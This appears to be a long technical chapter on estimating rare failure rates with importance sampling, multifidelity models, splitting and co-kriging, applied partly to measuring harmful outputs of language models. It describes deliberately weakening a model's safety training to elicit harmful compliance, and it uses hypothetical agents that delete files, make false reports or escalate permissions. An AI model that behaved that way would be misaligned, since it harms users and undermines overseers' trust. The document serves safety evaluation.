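The image-sharing platform Pinterest has used sampling of this kind every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system. It estimates the share of views that go to content violating a given policy, which requires labels for a sample drawn from tens of millions of items. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to

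w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the number of views that day, and s is a risk score from one of the company's safety models. The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and risk affect the choice, and both are 1 in production. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance of selection above zero, even if its score is close to zero. Items without a score, which are often new, get the day's median score so they stay in the sample. A language model then labels the selected items (its mistakes are a separate problem), and the estimate divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection.

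Adding the risk score to sampling by views made the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times as high, depending on the policy. User reports would not have been a good substitute because they correlated only weakly with the measured rates.

Sampling where failures are common and reweighting each draw back to the original distribution is known as importance sampling. Its main risk is that a few draws end up with huge weights. A common check is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted draws that would give the same precision. If a_i is the weight of draw i in the estimate, Pinterest calculates it as

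(Σ a_i)² / Σ a_i²

Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations, and drew samples of 10,000 with different values of γ:

| γ | Violations in the sample | Effective sample size, as a share of draws | Width of the 95% interval, relative to γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | not given | about 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 43% | 1 |
| 2 | not given | 8% | about 0.85 |
| 4 | 20% | 1% | 2.9 |

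At γ = 4, violations make up a fifth of the sample, but the estimate is worse than with no risk score. High-scoring items take up most of the sample, so a violation with a low score is very unlikely to be selected and gets a very large weight if it is. The researchers recommend the smallest γ that yields enough violations.

The effective sample size can mislead because it doesn't depend on how the weights relate to the outcomes. In the hypothetical evaluator's two-phase design, 1,800 runs give a variance 3.5 times lower than 1,800 random runs would, yet the effective sample size is about 1,530, which suggests a small loss of precision. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated risk scores much less accurate, the interval became 63% wider, but the effective sample size rose slightly. The number of violations found fell, which was a better warning. The estimate stayed unbiased despite the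 less accurate scores, because the reweighting uses each case's actual chance of selection.

### Letting a cheap model propose the inputs

Pinterest chooses from a fixed list of items. Engineers can often generate new inputs instead, such as the load on a beam, and this would also be possible for an AI evaluator with a program that builds tasks from adjustable settings. They use a method called multifidelity importance sampling, which Kramer, Marques and colleagues (2019), in *Multifidelity probability estimation via fusion of estimators*, lay out roughly as follows:

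1. Draw many inputs z from their original distribution p(z) and run the cheap model on them.
2. Fit a new distribution q(z) to the inputs on which the cheap model fails.
3. Draw new inputs from q(z) and run the expensive model on those.
4. Multiply each failure of the expensive model by p(z)/q(z), and average over all the draws.

If q produces some kind of input 20 times as often as p does, a failure on such an input counts as one twentieth of a failure. The cheap model is used only to choose inputs, and the expensive model's result determines whether each one is a failure. Chakroborty, Dhulipala and Shields (2024), in *Covariance-free Bi-fidelity Control Variates Importance Sampling for Rare Event Reliability Analysis*, call this filtering, as opposed to fusion, which combines the outputs of both models as a control variate does. They also state that, for the estimate to be unbiased, q must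 be above zero wherever the expensive model can fail.

That rules out the most obvious choice of q, which would draw only inputs on which the cheap model fails and so leave out every failure that it misses. Cheng and Doostan (2025), in *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, use a softer version. Their cheap model gives a number h(z) that is negative for failures, and they set

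q(z) ∝ exp(−ℓ × tanh h(z)) × p(z)

The tanh function maps h(z) to a value between −1 and 1, so no input is over-sampled relative to another by a factor of more than e^(2ℓ), which is about 55 when ℓ = 2. A larger ℓ concentrates the expensive runs where the cheap model predicts failure, and gives more weight to any failure outside that region. The parameter ℓ has the same role as Pinterest's γ.

An evaluator with several cheap models may not know which is best for choosing inputs. Kramer and colleagues make a separate estimate with each model, then average them, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. In a simulation of a turbulent jet, this took 65% less computing time than importance sampling with the expensive model alone, at similar precision. With very few failures, though, the average could be too low. If the inputs chosen with one cheap model miss a whole class of failures, that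 model's estimate will tend to be low and to have a small measured variance, so it will get too much weight.

### Simulated driving

Waymo, which develops self-driving cars, needs an accident rate and examples of accidents for its engineers to study. Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, tried to get both from the same simulations. They had 44,911 recorded stretches of driving, each with 32 simulated continuations, and scored each stretch by how close the car came to a collision. They set the threshold so that 1% of stretches counted as near-accidents. The cheap score used 5 of the 32 continuations.

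Using resources equal to 50 full evaluations, the researchers trained a Gaussian-process model, which predicts scores for untested cases from similar tested ones. At each step, the method picked the stretch and level of realism that would most reduce uncertainty about the near-accident rate for the resources used. The researchers then drew about 2,250 stretches for full evaluation, favoring those with high predicted risk, and reweighted the results. Reweighting keeps the estimate unbiased even if the predictions are wrong.

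The sample contained 51% of all the near-accidents, compared with 5% for a random sample of the same size. The paper reports a variance about 15 times lower than the random baseline's and 6 times lower than that of importance sampling with an existing difficulty score. The factor of 15 probably overstates the improvement. By the standard formula, plain counting on 2,250 stretches has a relative variance of about 0.044, while the random baseline's was 0.135, apparently because the researchers drew its sample using random scores, which gave it unequal weights for no benefit. Compared with plain counting, the improvement is closer to a factor of 5.

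The cheap measurement helped mainly with finding near-accidents. Without it, the method found 39% of them instead of 51%, but estimated the rate about as precisely. The method needs a graded score, such as the time to collision, and Sinha and colleagues note that this limits its use where the only outcome is yes or no.

### Learning from weaker agents

When the outcome is yes or no and failures are very rare, the evaluator can't learn where the model fails by testing it. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in a simulated humanoid that DeepMind had trained to stand. After 300,000 training episodes, the humanoid fell about once in 110,000 attempts. Collecting enough falls to train a predictor would have taken far more episodes than training the humanoid did.

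They instead used earlier versions of the same agent, which fell much more often and whose falls had already been recorded during training. They trained a neural network to predict the chance of a fall from the starting position and the stage of training. To estimate the final agent's failure rate, they drew starting positions at random, kept each one with a probability that rose with its predicted risk, ran the agent from those they kept and reweighted the results. They prove that the best probability of keeping a position is proportional to the square root of its risk, as in active evaluation.

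Estimating the true failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, a 34-fold reduction. For a simulated racing car, where failure meant hitting a wall, it took 750 instead of 11,000, a 14-fold reduction.

The predictor can be wrong about the final agent's failure rate and still be useful, as long as the final agent and the earlier version tend to fail in the same situations. If the final agent fails 100 times less often than the earlier version from every starting position, the predictions will be 100 times too high, but the evaluator will still sample the positions in the right proportions. If the final agent fails in new ways, the predictor may rate those situations as safe, and most evaluations will then underestimate the failure rate. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain random sampling in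 parallel. If the random sample contains at least several failures, the evaluator uses its result and has at worst doubled the number of runs.

This assumption could be a serious problem for language models. A developer who sees an early version deleting files will probably train that behavior away, so the remaining failures may be of kinds that rarely appear in the early version's record.

### Finding failures and estimating their rate

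Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to find a single failure, by repeatedly drawing a batch of starting positions and running the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. This took 33 episodes instead of 110,000 for the humanoid, and 5 instead of 1,000 for the car. These reductions, about 3,100-fold and 198-fold, are far larger than those for estimating the failure rate. This is because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate of the rate has to account for all failures, including those from starting positions that look safe.

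In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) describe a method designed only to search for failures. They tested two automated driving systems with a fast, simple simulator and a slow, realistic one. They trained a classifier on 592 scenarios run in both to predict whether the simulators would agree on the outcome. An evolutionary algorithm then generated new scenarios, altering the most dangerous ones to make them worse. Each new scenario ran in the simple simulator if the classifier predicted agreement, and in the realistic one otherwise. The method found 2.1 times as many failures as a search with the realistic simulator alone, while running that simulator 31% fewer times.

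The simple simulator was very bad at detecting failures, catching only 11% of them for one driving system and 25% for the other. It agreed with the realistic simulator on 78.5% and 62.3% of scenarios respectively, but mostly on safe ones. Because failures were rare and sensitivity was so low, Neyman allocation could reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1.3. The simulator was still good enough for a search because it could quickly rule out many safe scenarios.

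The fraction of a search's cases that fail can't serve as a failure rate. In a test of emergency braking, the same driving system failed in 2% of the scenarios when the search used the simple simulator, 20% when it used the realistic one and 60% with SimFusion. These figures measure how good each search was at finding failures. Each search kept moving toward failures, so nobody knows how likely it was to choose any given scenario, and the results can't be corrected by dividing by that probability. For the same reason, if human red-teamers get a model to misbehave in 40 of 500 attempts, its failure rate can't be estimated from those numbers.

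Missed failures also matter less in a search than in an estimate of the failure rate. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had been run only in the simple simulator and had passed. When they ran these in the realistic simulator, 20% were failures for one system and 16% for the other. A search that has already found hundreds of failures is still useful without these, but an estimate of the rate would be too low unless the evaluator gave a random share of the passes an expensive run and weighted the results accordingly, as in two-phase sampling.

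Evaluators can still use the failures from a search to improve an estimate. They can run the probe on those failures to look for kinds that the probe misses, then put tasks similar to the missed ones in a separate group and sample that group more heavily. But they should not count the failures that the search found.

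## Estimating a rate from less safe versions of the model

The methods so far all take their final measurements on the model under test. The evaluator can choose which tasks to give the model, but if the model fails on a task once in 1,000 runs, nearly all runs of that task will still be harmless. Developers usually have versions of the same model that fail more often, such as an earlier checkpoint or one with less safety training, and they can also deliberately weaken a finished model's safeguards. The evaluator can collect many failures from such a version, but must then estimate how often the original model would have produced the same ones.

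### Rare tokens in small models

Researchers began with a much simpler version of the problem. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a small language model outputs one particular token (a word or part of a word) when it always picks the likeliest token and its inputs come from a formally specified distribution. The paper compares two kinds of method. One, importance sampling over inputs, searches for inputs that produce the token and then reweights them. The other, activation extrapolation, fits a simple probability distribution to the model's internal activations and calculates how often the model would choose the token under that distribution.

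The slides *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs* outline one way to estimate how often a model outputs a target token. The evaluator samples the model's logits, the scores it gives every possible next token, and splits each sample into a part along some important direction and a remainder. They then combine every first part with every remainder and count how often the target token scores highest. With 10,000 samples, there are 100 million combinations, so the estimate can go far below 1 in 10,000. But the method treats the two parts as independent. Parulekar and Liu find that it tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events, while searching for inputs that produce the token often finds none and returns an estimate of zero.

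The rate of harmful behavior is harder to estimate this way because harm depends on a whole response rather than one token. Reweighting inputs also requires their exact probabilities, which nobody has for real user requests.

### Reweighting the outputs

Angell and colleagues keep the input fixed and apply importance sampling to the outputs. Let P(y) be the probability that the original model produces output y on a given task, and Q(y) the probability that the less safe version does. Let h(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The original model's chance of failing is

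Σ P(y) h(y) = Σ Q(y) × { P(y)/Q(y) } × h(y)

The right-hand side is an average over the less safe version's outputs. So the evaluator runs that version n times, gives each failure the weight P(y)/Q(y), adds up the weights and divides by n. The estimate is unbiased as long as the less safe version can produce every failure that the original can.

The evaluator can calculate the weights exactly because a language model assigns a probability to each token it might write next. The evaluator runs the finished output through both versions of the model, takes the ratio of the two probabilities for each token, and multiplies the ratios together. In an agent run, the probabilities of the tools' responses cancel, because those responses depend on what the model did and not on which version did it.

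Suppose the original model fails on a task once in 1,000 runs, and the less safe version fails in 20% of runs, in the same ways and in the same proportions. Each of the less safe version's failures then has a weight of 0.001/0.2, or 1/200. Running the less safe version 100 times produces 20 failures on average, and the resulting estimate of the original model's failure rate has a relative standard error of 20%. Reaching the same relative standard error by counting the original model's own failures would take about 25,000 runs.

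Real versions don't fail in identical proportions. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts. If r is the share of the less safe version's runs that fail, the squared relative standard error is

(1/n) × { (1 − r)/r + V/r }

Here V is the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their average, which measures how unequal the weights are. The first part shrinks as the less safe version fails more often. The second part is zero only if that version multiplies the probability of every failing output by the same factor.

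The second part can dominate. Suppose half of the original model's failures are deleted files and half are false reports. The less safe version still fails in 20% of runs, but it deletes files in 19.9% of runs and makes false reports in only 0.1%. Each deletion then has a weight of 0.0025 and each false report a weight of 0.5. In 90% of studies with 100 runs, no false report occurs and the estimate is about 1 in 2,000, half the true rate. In most of the others, a single false report raises the estimate to more than five times the true rate. The relative standard error is 158% instead of 20%.

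The usual check, the effective sample size, would not reveal this. If the evaluator has seen only deletions, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is as high as it can be. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed effective sample size can't rule out a kind of failure that the sample has missed.

Reweighting outputs also doesn't help with differences between tasks. At best, it replaces the yes-or-no result of a run with the exact chance of failure on that task, which removes the prediction noise. If the model always fails on 1 task in 1,000 and never on the rest, a sample of 100 tasks will include none of the dangerous ones about 90% of the time, however unsafe the other version is. The evaluator would also need to use cheap scores to choose tasks.

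### Five models and 313 requests

Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without trying to trick the models into answering. They first drew 10,000 ordinary responses to each request. An automated judge scored each response from 0 to 1, and responses scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model always picks the likeliest token | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
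|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

They then made less safe versions of each model by shifting its internal activations as it generated responses. A stronger shift produced more harmful responses but also made the version less like the original, which increased the variance of the weights. To choose the settings, they collected responses from a random mixture of versions for a tenth of the requests. They picked the settings that gave the highest probability to the harmful responses, weighting each response by how likely the original model was to produce it. This let them compare settings without sampling new responses for each one.

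The reweighted estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no failures 95% of the time at that rate. They got similar results for flattery and made-up facts on two of the models. The advantage over ordinary sampling was largest when the behavior was rarest.

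At the lowest rates, though, the researchers had little to compare the estimates with. A set of 10,000 ordinary samples will contain no failure 37% of the time if the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The researchers left requests with no failures out of the comparison. At that rate, the remaining sets contain about 1.6 failures on average instead of 1, so the reference figures are too high. Some estimates are far lower. One, for Phi-4, is 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm with any feasible number of ordinary samples.

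### Why long agent runs are hard

Each response in these tests was a single answer to a single request. An agent may write thousands of tokens in one run, and small differences between the two versions build up with every token.

Statisticians measure the difference between two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Take the original model's failing runs. For each one, compute the logarithm of its probability among the original's failures divided by its probability among the less safe version's failures. The average of these logarithms is the divergence D, in units called nats. V from the error formula satisfies

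1 + V ≥ e^D

because 1 + V is the average of the same ratios without the logarithm. The number of runs needed therefore grows at least exponentially with D. Yang and colleagues give a related result for all runs, not only failing ones, in which the effective sample size as a share of the runs falls exponentially with a similar divergence.

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the divergences of the individual tokens add up. Suppose they average 0.01 nats, a small difference, about the same as between a 50–50 and a 57–43 choice between two words. Over 2,000 tokens, this adds up to 20 nats, and e^20 is about 485 million. The evaluator would need at least that many runs to get one run's worth of information about the failures. Plain counting would be better for any failure rate above 1 in 485 million.

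With far fewer runs than that, nearly all the weights are tiny, and the sample will probably miss the few large ones that should make up most of the total. This is called weight degeneracy, and it usually makes the estimate much too low. The weights of all runs, including harmless ones, should average 1, so an average of 0.01 means something is wrong. But an average near 1 doesn't guarantee that the estimate is accurate. In the example with false reports, the missing failures account for only 0.0005 of the total weight, too little to noticeably change the average.

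Angell and colleagues described how to extend their method to longer interactions but did not test this extension. In their formula for models that reason before answering, the weight covers both the reasoning and the answer, even if the judge sees only the answer.

### Keeping the two versions close

To reduce the variance, Angell and colleagues sometimes sample only the first part of a response from the less safe version and the rest from the original model. The ratio for each later token is then 1, so those tokens add nothing to the variance. If the versions differ for 100 tokens instead of 2,000, the total divergence in the example drops from 20 nats to 1 nat. This works well when the first few words largely determine whether the model refuses.

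A failure in an agent run may begin much later. An evaluator could, for example, use the less safe version only for the turn after a tool denies the model permission, and the original model for all other turns. The estimate would remain unbiased, but failures that start at any other point would be as rare as before. If one such failure occurred in 100 runs, it would have a weight of 1 and add one percentage point to the estimate, which is ten times the true rate of 1 in 1,000.

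Angell and colleagues also mix the two versions' probabilities at each token. If each version supplies half of the mixture, no token's ratio can exceed 2, but the product of the ratios can still be enormous after 100 tokens. Mixing whole runs gives a much stronger guarantee. The evaluator tosses a coin before each run to choose the version that generates all of it, then calculates the run's weight using the average of the two versions' probabilities for the whole run. No weight can then exceed 2, and the variance is at most about twice that of counting with the same number of runs, so at worst the estimate is about as precise as counting with half as many runs.

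Yang and colleagues instead search for a less safe version that is better for estimating the rate. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, adjusts the model's weights in small steps. Each step makes the failure more likely while penalizing departures from the original model's token probabilities. The method increases this penalty when the importance weights become too unequal.

Failures are too rare at first to guide the search, so the search follows a substitute score that the evaluator chooses. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the score might be the probability of writing a delete command. A score that also covers behavior other than failures does little harm, because false alarms only waste samples. But if the score misses some failures, those failures may become so rare in the new version that the estimate is unreliable. A probe with low sensitivity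 causes the same problem in two-phase sampling.

They tested this on more than 300 events in two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computation spent on training. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, the typical 95th-percentile error for events rarer than 1 in 10 million was a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude). This is imprecise but still useful for events too rare for plain sampling to find.

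These events were the appearance of a given token in an output of up to 50 tokens. The researchers chose them so that they could check their estimates. At each step of an ordinary run, the model assigns a probability to the target being the next token. Adding up those probabilities until the target first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, even if the target never appears in any run. An evaluator could do the same for a failure that always begins with one specific token, but few harmful behaviors are so easy to define.

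### Extrapolating along a path between versions

A less safe version can also be useful without any weights. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri measure how the failure rate changes as a model becomes gradually safer, then extend the trend to the original model. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, creates a series of intermediate models by averaging the logits of the two versions at every token:

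logits(α) = α × (original) + (1 − α) × (less safe)

At α = 0, this is the less safe version, and at α = 1, it is the original. The steps for each harmful request are:

1. Start at α = 0.95 and move down in steps of 0.05, with 10 runs at each, until the model complies at least half the time.
2. Move back up toward the original, with between 13 and 100 runs at each step, until no run complies.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate as a function of α, and extend it to α = 1.

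For example, if the model complies in 10% of runs at α = 0.7 and 1% at α = 0.8, the line reaches 0.01% at α = 1.

They tested Logit Path Extrapolation on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a version of it that no longer tended to refuse. From 200 harmful requests, they kept those that the original never complied with in 100 runs. Some of these got at least one compliant answer in 100,000 runs, and others got none. They measured how well each method separated the two groups by the chance that it gave a request from the first group a higher estimate than one from the second. Logit Path Extrapolation did as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs, and it did better than importance sampling.

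This result is weaker evidence about failure rates than it may seem. The measure depends only on the order of the estimates, so the method would have scored just as well if every estimate had been 100 times too high. The importance sampling in the comparison also drew every response entirely from the less safe version, without the switching and mixing that Angell and colleagues use to limit the weights.

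Pernice and Aranguri found the straight line by experiment, and they say it may not hold in other settings. If the compliance rate in the example fell twice as fast on the logarithmic scale beyond α = 0.8, the true rate would be 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000. More runs along the path would not correct this, because the estimator is not guaranteed to be unbiased. Extrapolation also magnifies chance errors. Observing two compliant runs in 100 instead of one at α = 0.8 would raise the estimate at α = 1 about eightfold.

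The method only counts failures, so it has no weights that could degenerate over a long run. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying it to whole evaluations, including conversations with several turns. It seems most promising for long agent runs, provided that someone first checks that the straight line holds for failures common enough to count directly.

### Splitting a run partway through

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. If L₁, L₂ and so on are increasing levels of some danger score, and a run fails when it passes the last one, the failure rate is a product:

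P(failure) = P(pass L₁) × P(pass L₂, given L₁) × … × P(pass L_K, given L_{K−1})

A rate of 1 in a million could be broken into six steps, each with a 10% chance. With 1,000 independent runs at each step, the estimate's relative standard error is about 23%. Plain counting would need nearly 19 million runs to get the same relative error.

Getting new runs that have already passed a given level is difficult. Parulekar and Liu do this with a model's internal activations. At each level, they discard the activations with low scores, copy the others and randomly change the copies. The ideal form of this method is unbiased, but theirs is unbiased only if the distribution they fit to the activations is correct. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method called RARETRAP, which builds sets of prompts and responses at rising levels of severity.

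With outputs, the evaluator can copy an unfinished response and have the model complete it again, since it will probably choose different words. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) uses this idea along with a learned "twist function", which scores an unfinished response by how it is likely to end. In August 2026, Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng adapted that approach to rare events in *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*. However, a twist function can be hard to learn. As Yang and colleagues point out, when the outcome is yes or no, the 2024 method has to learn from examples of the failure, which may be too rare to collect.

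In a later paper, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), the same four researchers drop the learned component and borrow a method from simulations of molecules. They start many responses with equal weights and pause them at regular intervals. At each pause, they group similar unfinished responses, copy some and discard others so that every group has about the same number, and divide each group's total weight equally among its members. At the end, they add up the weights of the failures.

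Suppose 2 of 100 unfinished responses look dangerous. After the regrouping, there are 50 copies of those two, each with a weight of 0.0004, and 50 harmless-looking responses, each with a weight of 0.0196. If 5 of the dangerous-looking copies end in failure, the estimate is 0.2%. If one of the harmless-looking responses also fails, the estimate rises by almost 2 percentage points. The estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups, but bad groups make it very imprecise.

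The gains so far are small. In one test, a tiny model wrote children's stories, and the rare event was a toxic story, which occurred about once in 80,000. The best way of grouping used the model's internal activations early in the story and a toxicity score later. It was as accurate as plain counting with 2.2 times as many samples, but its typical error was still larger than the rate itself. With the toxicity score alone, the method was only as accurate as plain counting with 0.38 times as many samples, so plain counting would have been better. By the same calculation, Angell and colleagues' method, as Liu and colleagues ran it on this prompt, was as accurate as plain counting with about 0.6 times as many samples, so the 10-to-20-fold saving doesn't carry over to every case.

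Samples from splitting remain useful if the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another story prompt after generating the samples, which made failures 6.6 times as common. When they had grouped by activations, their splitting estimates were still within about 2% of the reference. The two methods that sample from an altered model gave less than half the correct rate, because they had concentrated on outputs that counted as failures under the old definition.

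Splitting could also suit expensive agent runs, since every continuation comes from the original model, so there is no product of token ratios to degenerate. Suppose the hypothetical model fails only after a tool denies it permission. This happens in 2% of runs, and the model fails in 5% of those. Reaching the denial costs $40, and finishing and reviewing the run costs $10. The evaluator could spend half of the $100,000 on 1,250 unfinished runs, of which about 25 would reach a denial. They could save the sandbox state in those 25 and use the other half of the budget to finish each one 200 times. The relative standard error would be about 21%, compared with 71% for counting failures in 2,000 complete runs.

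That assumes all denials are equally dangerous. If only one in five can lead to failure, and those do so 25% of the time, the error rises to about 45%, because the 25 saved runs contain only about five dangerous ones. Finishing them more times wouldn't help. The calculation also relies on knowing where failures start. If some happen without a denial, the evaluator also has to finish a random share of the other runs and weight any failures among them accordingly.

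### The worst query in a deployment

A failure rate averages over tasks, but a developer may also want to know how dangerous the worst request will be. Small changes in wording often changed the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude when Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, Phi-4's rate rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewrite.

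Jones and colleagues' *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* addresses this question by estimating, for each of many queries, the probability that the model shows the behavior in response. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to extrapolate the upper tail of these probabilities to deployments with many more queries than the evaluation.

Let F(τ) be the share of queries with a risk of at most τ. If a deployment has n independent queries, the chance that at least one of them has a risk above τ is

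1 − F(τ)^n

Suppose 1 query in 10,000 has a risk above 10%. A deployment with 1,000 queries has about a 10% chance of including one, while a deployment with 100,000 almost certainly will. Angell and colleagues use this formula with the risks they measured. From the estimated risks of 30% of their rewritten requests, they predicted the worst risks among the other 70% fairly well. But measured risks alone provide no information about queries more dangerous than any in the evaluation. Jones and colleagues extrapolate to such queries by assuming that the tail keeps the same shape.

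Their result can't replace a failure rate, because two models with the same failure rate can have very different risks on their worst queries. If a model fails once in 1,000 runs on every query, its worst query has a risk of 0.1% no matter how many queries are sampled. If a model always fails on 1 query in 1,000 and never on the others, a sample of 10,000 queries will almost certainly include one with a risk of 100%. Pernice and Aranguri add that the trend Jones and colleagues found may have more to do with differences between the prompts in a dataset than with the randomness of a model's outputs.

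The forecast also depends on the risk estimates it uses. Angell and colleagues explain that Jones and colleagues used the probability of a specific handwritten answer instead of measuring risks by repeated sampling, which takes a lot of compute. Computing this probability takes a single pass through the model, but it leaves out every other harmful answer. Importance sampling over outputs could give better risk estimates for the same forecast.

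### Access to token probabilities

Several of these methods are available only to the developer or to someone with similar access:

| Method | Token probabilities | Other requirements | Unbiased for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over outputs | Needed from both versions | A less safe version | Yes |
| Logit Path Extrapolation | Full logits needed from both versions during sampling | A less safe version | No |
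| Weighted ensemble | Not needed | A way to resume unfinished runs | Yes |
| Forecasting the worst query | Needed only if a fixed answer stands in for the behavior | Risk estimates for many queries | Estimates a different quantity |

An outside evaluator of a commercial model may see only its text. Importance sampling is then impossible, even if the developer also provides a less safe version, because the evaluator cannot calculate the weights. The weighted ensemble could still work if the developer lets the evaluator resume runs, but the evaluator could not use the model's internal activations to group them. Liu and colleagues suggest grouping by the danger score alone or by the output of a separate text-embedding model. They have not tested the embedding model, and grouping by the score alone did worse than plain counting on the toxic stories.

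## Co-kriging: predicting failure across scenarios

The estimators so far produce an average failure rate for the whole population or a few groups of tasks. An evaluator may also want to know which tasks are dangerous, including tasks that never get an expensive run. Co-kriging is a Gaussian-process model that predicts an expensive measurement from a cheap one plus a learned discrepancy, which can vary by type of task. It requires assumptions about how failures vary across tasks, which the random-sampling methods don't need.

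### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process treats an unknown function as random. It assumes that the function's values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution, with correlations that depend on how close the inputs are. A common choice for the correlation between two inputs a distance d apart is

exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades.

Suppose engineers measure the stress on a beam under one load and find it two standard deviations above average. If the stresses under that load and a new one have correlation r, the engineers should predict a stress 2r standard deviations above average for the new load, and a fraction 1 − r² of the original variance remains. If the new load is half a length scale from the first, r is 0.88, so the predicted stress is 1.8 standard deviations above average and 22% of the variance remains. At two length scales,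 r is 0.14, so the predicted stress is 0.3 standard deviations above average and 98% of the variance remains. With many measurements, the prediction is a weighted combination of all of them.

### The Kennedy–O'Hagan model

In 2000, the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a way to link computer simulations that run at several levels of accuracy. *Bayesian analysis of hierarchical multi-fidelity codes* (2011) describes their model as a particular case of co-kriging, an established method in geostatistics. For two levels, it is

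expensive(x) = b × cheap(x) + δ(x)

Here x is the scenario, b is a scale factor and δ(x) is the discrepancy. The cheap response and the discrepancy are independent Gaussian processes. *Bayesian Emulation of Multi-fidelity Earth System Modelling Using Hierarchical Gaussian Processes* (2026) gives the same equation and extends it to any number of levels by linking each level to the next.

To learn the discrepancy, the evaluator needs paired runs. The steps are roughly:

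1. Run the cheap measurement on many scenarios and fit a Gaussian process to the results.
2. Run the expensive measurement on some of the same scenarios.
3. Subtract b times the cheap result from each expensive one.
4. Fit a second Gaussian process to the remainders, and use it to predict the discrepancy elsewhere.

In practice, software sets b and the length scales to the values that make the observed data most probable. If the remainders are around 0.9 for database tasks and 0.1 for spreadsheet tasks, the predicted discrepancy for a new database task will be close to 0.9. For a task unlike either kind, the prediction returns to an overall average, with a wide margin of error. A control variate, by contrast, applies one coefficient to the whole population.

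The model requires measurements that can be ranked from worst to best. *A graphical multi-fidelity Gaussian process model* (2021) describes five simulators of particle collisions that can't be ranked this way because they simplify different things, and gets better predictions by linking them in a graph. AI evaluators could have the same problem. For example, a chat test with human reviewers and a simulated environment with an automated grader are each more realistic in a different respect.

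### Yes-or-no outcomes

If the outcome is yes or no, adding a discrepancy to a probability could push it below 0 or above 1. Klyuchnikov and Burnaev (2018), in *Gaussian Process Classification for Variable Fidelity Data*, avoid this by applying the Kennedy–O'Hagan equation to hidden scores instead. Each score is the log-odds of a "yes", ln(p/(1 − p)), and a logistic curve turns it back into a probability:

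p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 means a 50% chance of failure, −4 means 1.8%, and −6.9 means about 0.1%. *Multi-fidelity classification using Gaussian processes* (2019) uses the same logistic curve to convert scores to probabilities.

The hidden scores can't be calculated exactly, so Klyuchnikov and Burnaev find the most probable ones and fit a normal distribution around them. This is fast, but they cite a comparison in which a method about ten times slower gave more accurate probabilities. Accurate probabilities matter here because a failure rate is an average of them.

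The experiments used a majority vote of online workers as the trusted label and one random worker's answer as the cheap one. With 75 trusted labels and 225 cheap ones, co-kriging ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 85.1% of the time on music clips. An ordinary Gaussian process did so 77.2% of the time with the trusted labels alone and 84.9% when it pooled both kinds as if they were equally good. Nearly all of co-kriging's gain over using trusted labels alone therefore came from having more labels. On a second dataset, which covered sentence sentiment, co-kriging did no better than guessing.

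If the cheap labels are pure noise, the scale factor falls to zero and the fitted model depends only on the trusted labels. On artificial data, spending the whole budget on cheap labels worked best when they were accurate, and spending it all on trusted labels worked best when they were not. Co-kriging had a slight advantage only when the cheap labels were moderately accurate.

### One scenario worked through

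Suppose the cheap probe gives a scenario a failure score of −4, which is a 1.8% chance of failure. From paired runs on other scenarios, the evaluator has estimated a scale of 1.1. For this scenario, the predicted discrepancy has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The expected score for the expensive run is

1.1 × (−4) + 0.5 = −3.9

which corresponds to a failure rate of 2.0%. The 95% range for the score is −3.9 ± 1.96 × 0.8, or −5.47 to −2.33, so the failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 8.9%. Its average over the whole distribution is about 2.7%. This is higher than 2.0% because the logistic curve is steeper above −3.9 than below it, so a score that is one point too low changes the rate less than a score that is one point too high.

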